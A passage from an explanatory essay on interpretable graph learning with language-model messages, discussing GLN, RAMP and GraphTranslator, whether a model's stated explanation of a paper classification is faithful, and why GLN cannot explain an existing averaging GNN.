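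Kim and colleagues come close to testing how the predictor uses the text. They show two papers that the language model misclassified from the title and abstract but classified correctly with GLN's texts, and they ask it to explain its choice. For the one titled "Age-delay tradeoffs in queueing systems", the model cited terms such as scheduling and queueing, which the researchers attribute to the neighbours. But "queueing" is in the paper's own title, which the model also had when it got the answer wrong. The explanation may be right about scheduling, but the model's own account isn't enough to establish that.

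Editing the text would be a better test, and is much easier than editing a vector. One could delete the sentence about scheduling and see whether the category changes. Results from concept bottleneck models suggest this is worth checking. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), only one of the methods compared reliably made better predictions after people corrected its concepts.

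#### Readable messages and useful ones

In *LLM as Graph Kernel*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) go back to messages that people can't read. They also use a language model for message passing, but the messages are "summary tokens", which are vectors from inside the model. They argue that compressing a text into a fixed summary or embedding before combining it with others loses details that a task may depend on. Their system, RAMP, therefore gives the model the target node's full text in every layer and gives longer texts more summary tokens. In training, the model learns to reconstruct a node's text from that node's tokens or from its neighbours' tokens.

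This criticism applies fully to GLN only without the residual connection, because that connection supplies the original texts again. But messages may not stay readable. In RAMP, for example, nothing in training requires the tokens to make sense to a person, so explaining them would again require a verbalizer or a probe.

#### A different model from the one in use

GLN also can't explain an existing GNN. The averaging GNN, for example, can't distinguish A from the mixed paper C. GLN would probably describe A as a theory paper related to work on neural networks, and C as a mixed paper among other mixed papers. Both descriptions would be true of the papers and faithful to GLN's own representation. But they would be wrong as explanations of the averaging GNN, because they draw a distinction that this GNN doesn't preserve.

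GLN's texts closely resemble the targets that GraphTranslator's Producer wrote, which were guesses about what GraphSAGE's vector contains. In GLN, such a text is correct by definition because it is the representation, but this requires replacing GraphSAGE.
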